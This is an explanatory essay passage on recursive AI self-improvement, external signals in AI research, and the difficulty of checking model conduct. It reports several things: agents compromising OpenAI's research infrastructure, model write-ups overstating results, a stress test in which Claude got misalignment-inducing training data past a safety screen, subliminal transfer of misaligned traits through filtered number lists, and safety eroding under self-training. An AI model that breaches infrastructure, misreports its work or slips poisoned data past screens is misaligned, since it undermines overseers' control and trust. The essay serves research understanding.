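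Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has an independent chance e of making the answer irretrievably wrong, the probability that an answer of n tokens is right is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1% and n is 10,000, that is about one in 22,000. The calculation is correct, but models can notice a mistake and go back, so the errors are neither independent nor irretrievable. Some systems write long proofs and programs that pass independent checks, which is good evidence against the strong form of the argument.

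LeCun's alternative is a network that learns an abstract model of the world from observation, predicts the consequences of possible actions and uses those predictions to plan. Such a system might need far fewer observations than a language model does. But its prediction of what would happen if it pushed a glass off a table still comes from its own weights. If it trained only on such predictions, it would be in a closed loop, like any other model trained only on its own output. It would have to push a real glass to check whether its prediction was right.

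## What the limits mean for runaway improvement and for models' values

Even if closed loops stall, that doesn't rule out AI setting off the runaway improvement that Good described, because AI companies don't improve their models in closed loops. Models write much of the companies' code and suggest some of their experiments, but the companies run the code, carry out the experiments and measure the results against something other than a model's output. How far this process can improve models depends on how much outside evidence each improvement needs and what that evidence costs.

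### Where a laboratory's external signals come from

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives an example of a problem AI researchers work on. A researcher has about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and has to choose 500 million to train a small model. The score is the model's average prediction penalty on good held-out text in each language. An equal share would be about 55.5 million tokens per language, but the pool has only 12 million in Zulu, so the Zulu pages would have to repeat four or five times. It is hard to know beforehand whether repeating them works better than giving Zulu a smaller share, but the researcher can find out by training the model both ways and comparing the penalties. That comparison is an external signal even if an AI system proposed both versions and wrote all the code.

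| Signal | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of held-out text | Minutes of computing | Skills that better prediction doesn't bring |
| Test suites | Writing good tests | Cases nobody thought to test |
| Training experiments | About $100 for a batch of small ones, vastly more at full scale | Effects that appear only in larger models |
| Users' ratings and complaints | Releasing a product and waiting | Harm that users don't notice or don't mind |

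The $100 is the price of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at TasteVal's rate of $2.50 an hour. Small experiments are cheap enough for agents to run in large numbers, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and testing it on a large model can occupy many chips for weeks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) identifies computing power as a limit on progress that may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

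A signal also becomes less reliable the more a team uses it to choose between options. If a team picks the best of a thousand recipes by their score on one held-out set, part of the winner's lead is luck. TasteVal therefore shows the researcher one score and bases the final result on a second, hidden score.

### What AI systems now do in AI research

In November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks assigned by staff without human intervention. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

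For its September report, which covered earlier months, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If the November estimate used the same method, it describes the part of research that is easiest to check. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

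Agents can fail even when their work is easy to check, though. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. Inference code is fairly easy to test, so the agents presumably failed because it is hard to write.

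More activity may not mean more progress either. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, points out that lines of code per contributor at OpenAI rose about eightfold while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. This would be expected if computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run. But the same number of experiments could yield more if AI agents helped people choose better ones, and these figures can't show whether they did.

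The most detailed outside study of a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying internal benchmark results, computing budgets, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, and that the 1.9 estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

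### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

TasteVal isolates one part of research, deciding what experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same coding model and the same 40 chip-hours, and used the best human attempt at each of the eight tasks as the standard. If that attempt took 20 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is two.

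Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. The recent gains therefore come mainly from models needing less computing to reach a given result.

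The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from noise. In the strongest human runs, the expert first measured how much the score varied between identical training runs, then ignored any later gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This weakness is familiar, but it does more harm here because a researcher who accepts lucky results builds the next experiment on them.

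Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality. Most combined known methods or tuned existing ones, some altered a known method, and none contained a component that was missing from the literature. None of the human submissions contained such a component either, so the result doesn't prove that models can't invent. Forty hours on one chip may be a poor setting for invention.

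*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested invention more directly, by asking models to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models had an external signal throughout, but their write-ups still overstated what they had found and would have misled a laboratory that relied on them alone. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method. The test covered only one method, and the result may soon be out of date.

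### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what would have to be true for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Good ideas also tend to become harder to find. Acceleration sustains itself if

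ε₁ + ε₂ε₃ > 1.

Each ε is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. ε₁ is how much faster new algorithmic improvements arrive when algorithms are 1% better, with the models' ability to help held fixed. ε₂ is how much faster they arrive when models are 1% more capable, and ε₃ is how much more capable models become when algorithms are 1% better. For example, if ε₁ is 0.5 and ε₃ is 0.4, ε₂ has to exceed 1.25 to cross the threshold. This condition is a measurable version of the question about returns that Yudkowsky illustrated with a nuclear pile. Below the threshold, progress can still be very fast as long as companies keep adding chips and people.

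Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the available data that for AI progress to sustain itself, each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest the actual gain is about 9%. Over five points, gains of 15% per point would double research productivity, while gains of 9% would raise it by about half. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining, but that AI's effect on research productivity has been growing and could soon cross the threshold.

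TasteVal adds a factor that this estimate leaves out, which is that better-chosen experiments produce more progress from the same chips. On its recent trend, each point on the index makes experimental computing about 16% more productive. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that this would be enough for self-sustaining progress over most of the plausible range, provided that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to people, it is enough only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. When they put their trend into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the share of simulations in which improving research judgement alone produces runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median arrival of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these extrapolations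 naive, which is fair because the calculation assumes that results from one chip carry over to a company's whole research programme.

Sceptics expect much of the potential gain to be lost in each round of self-improvement. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects friction to keep AI-assisted research from compounding into runaway improvement. Costly experiments and weak judgement are two obvious sources of friction. Suppose agents do 80% of a project's work ten times as fast and the other 20% takes as long as before. The project finishes about 3.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents couldn't make it more than five times as fast. If the remaining 20% is spent waiting for large training runs, cleverer agents help only if they need fewer runs.

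The opposing view is that results in AI research are unusually easy to check, because the product is a model, and a few minutes of computing are enough to measure how well it predicts held-out text or passes a set of tests. Agents can also take over more of the slow 20% as they improve, so the fivefold limit could rise. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

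The sceptics are right that research judgement is weaker where no clean score exists, as TasteVal's "messy" test suggests. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and all the scores, and the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the human experts did not have to work under those conditions. Those who expect acceleration can still reasonably argue that a factor of two is a modest loss when the multiplier has been doubling every three months, and that the rate of improvement may be the same with and without a clean score.

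In the messy test, almost every run built its own substitute for the missing score. Opus 5.0, the better model, often assembled test sets from public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. This gave it more grounding than the older Opus 4.5, which mostly set aside part of its own training data and got scores that often predicted the real ones poorly.

Chen and colleagues note that nobody has measured how little grounding would be enough. The formulas for mixing real data into a self-trained lineage give an answer for simple models, but they cover how much real data is needed to preserve old knowledge. Forecasting self-improvement requires knowing how much outside evidence is needed to produce new ability. Computing budgets will limit the pace of improvement if a laboratory needs one full-scale experiment for every hundred small ones, but they may hardly matter for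 a while if it needs only one for every ten thousand.

Chen and colleagues distinguish two reasons people stay involved in setting the direction of research, which are to check whether results are right and to decide what deserves checking. Better verifiers can take over the first task but don't help with the second. Cunningham and colleagues add that a self-improvement loop could accelerate in the narrow skills that improve algorithms without a matching gain in broader ones. A runaway process like this would improve whatever its checks measure, so it is important to know what they leave out.

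### Why conduct is harder to check than skill

A program can check whether code sorts a list correctly, but checking whether a model gave honest advice is much harder. Suppose someone asks a model whether to put their savings into a restaurant, and the model encourages them. If the restaurant fails two years later, nobody can tell from the failure whether the advice was flattery, a reasonable judgement or a mistake. The same words could be honest from one model and manipulative from another. People also disagree about what a good answer would have been.

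Developers check some conduct automatically, for example by using logs to see whether an agent deleted a file it had been told to leave alone. But such checks cover only misconduct that somebody anticipated, so training for honesty, restraint and good judgement relies more on written principles, human ratings and models that judge other models. Model judges can reintroduce the learner's own blind spots into training, and if a judge is retrained on its own verdicts, its standards may drift.

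TasteVal shows how this can happen. After each run, an auditor built on Opus 5.5 looked for cheating, such as training on data that the rules put off limits. It found none in the final submissions of the newest models, including Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed by hand every violation that the auditor flagged, which guards against false accusations but would not catch cheating that the auditor missed. If Opus 5.5 bent the rules in a way that it also classifies as acceptable, this procedure might well have missed it.

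Models also judge AI safety research poorly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had discussed and rated the same proposals, and the benchmark kept only the ratings they felt strongly about. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement between human researchers. So even confident experts disagree fairly often, and a developer who trained a model to match their preferences would have the problems of any reward model.

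Sometimes the external signal about conduct is an accident. OpenAI's September report says that on July 20 the company shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release while it tightened security. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions, so a failure of conduct slowed part of the improvement loop. In August the company restricted its Astra model further because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability, and the computing power devoted to Astra-class experiments fell by another 59.2% in a week. The total hardly changed, because other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost.

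### How traits pass through model-written data

When models write training data for their successors, they can pass on traits that the data doesn't appear to contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a small GPT-4.1 model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every reply that was not a plain list, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the numbers came from a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but a model fine-tuned on the rest still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions.

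A simplified version of their proof shows why the subject of the data doesn't matter. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and acquiring a trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

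Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on lists of numbers therefore tends to pull the student towards the trait as well. The argument requires a shared starting point, and in the experiments the trait usually failed to pass between models built on different bases.

A company that trains a model on its own output, or on the output of a sibling model, meets that requirement. However, the effect can be fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traces it mainly to the few tokens where teachers with different traits would have differed, and finds that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppresses it. Developers could paraphrase prompts as a precaution, but it would be unwise to rely on that alone.

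Other training data does harm through content that looks harmless. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which researchers instructed Claude to write training data that would make a small model misaligned, and let Claude practise getting the data past a safety screen. With enough attempts Claude succeeded, mostly by writing fiction and role-play. The researchers had asked for this, so it isn't evidence that Claude would do it unprompted. But it shows that a screen can pass every document in a dataset that, as a whole, makes a model misaligned.

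Safe behaviour can erode during self-training without any bad intention. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after several kinds of self-training, including Absolute Zero, and found that safety tended to decline. Absolute Zero never rewards a model for refusing to help with a crime, so nothing preserves that habit while the weights change for other reasons. Even a perfectly reliable Python interpreter can't prevent this, because it checks only whether the answer was right.

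### When model-written material improves conduct

The same channel can carry good traits. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. On one test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas, their misbehaviour fell almost to zero. The advice examples concerned other people's choices, so the models must have applied something they learned to their own. Stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

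This is strong evidence that model-written data need not corrupt a model's values. It is weaker evidence that a model could maintain its own values in a closed loop, because Anthropic set the standard, chose the kind of material and compared the results. A model that wrote both the constitution and the tests could drift a long way without the drift appearing in its scores.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried the obvious method of training the models directly on cases like those in the test. Scores on that test improved, but behaviour in separate audits did not. A developer who had run only the test would have seen no reason to avoid this method. The audits revealed the problem because they put the models in situations the training hadn't covered. Writing such audits takes imagination and time, and a laboratory whose models change every few weeks will need new ones just as often.
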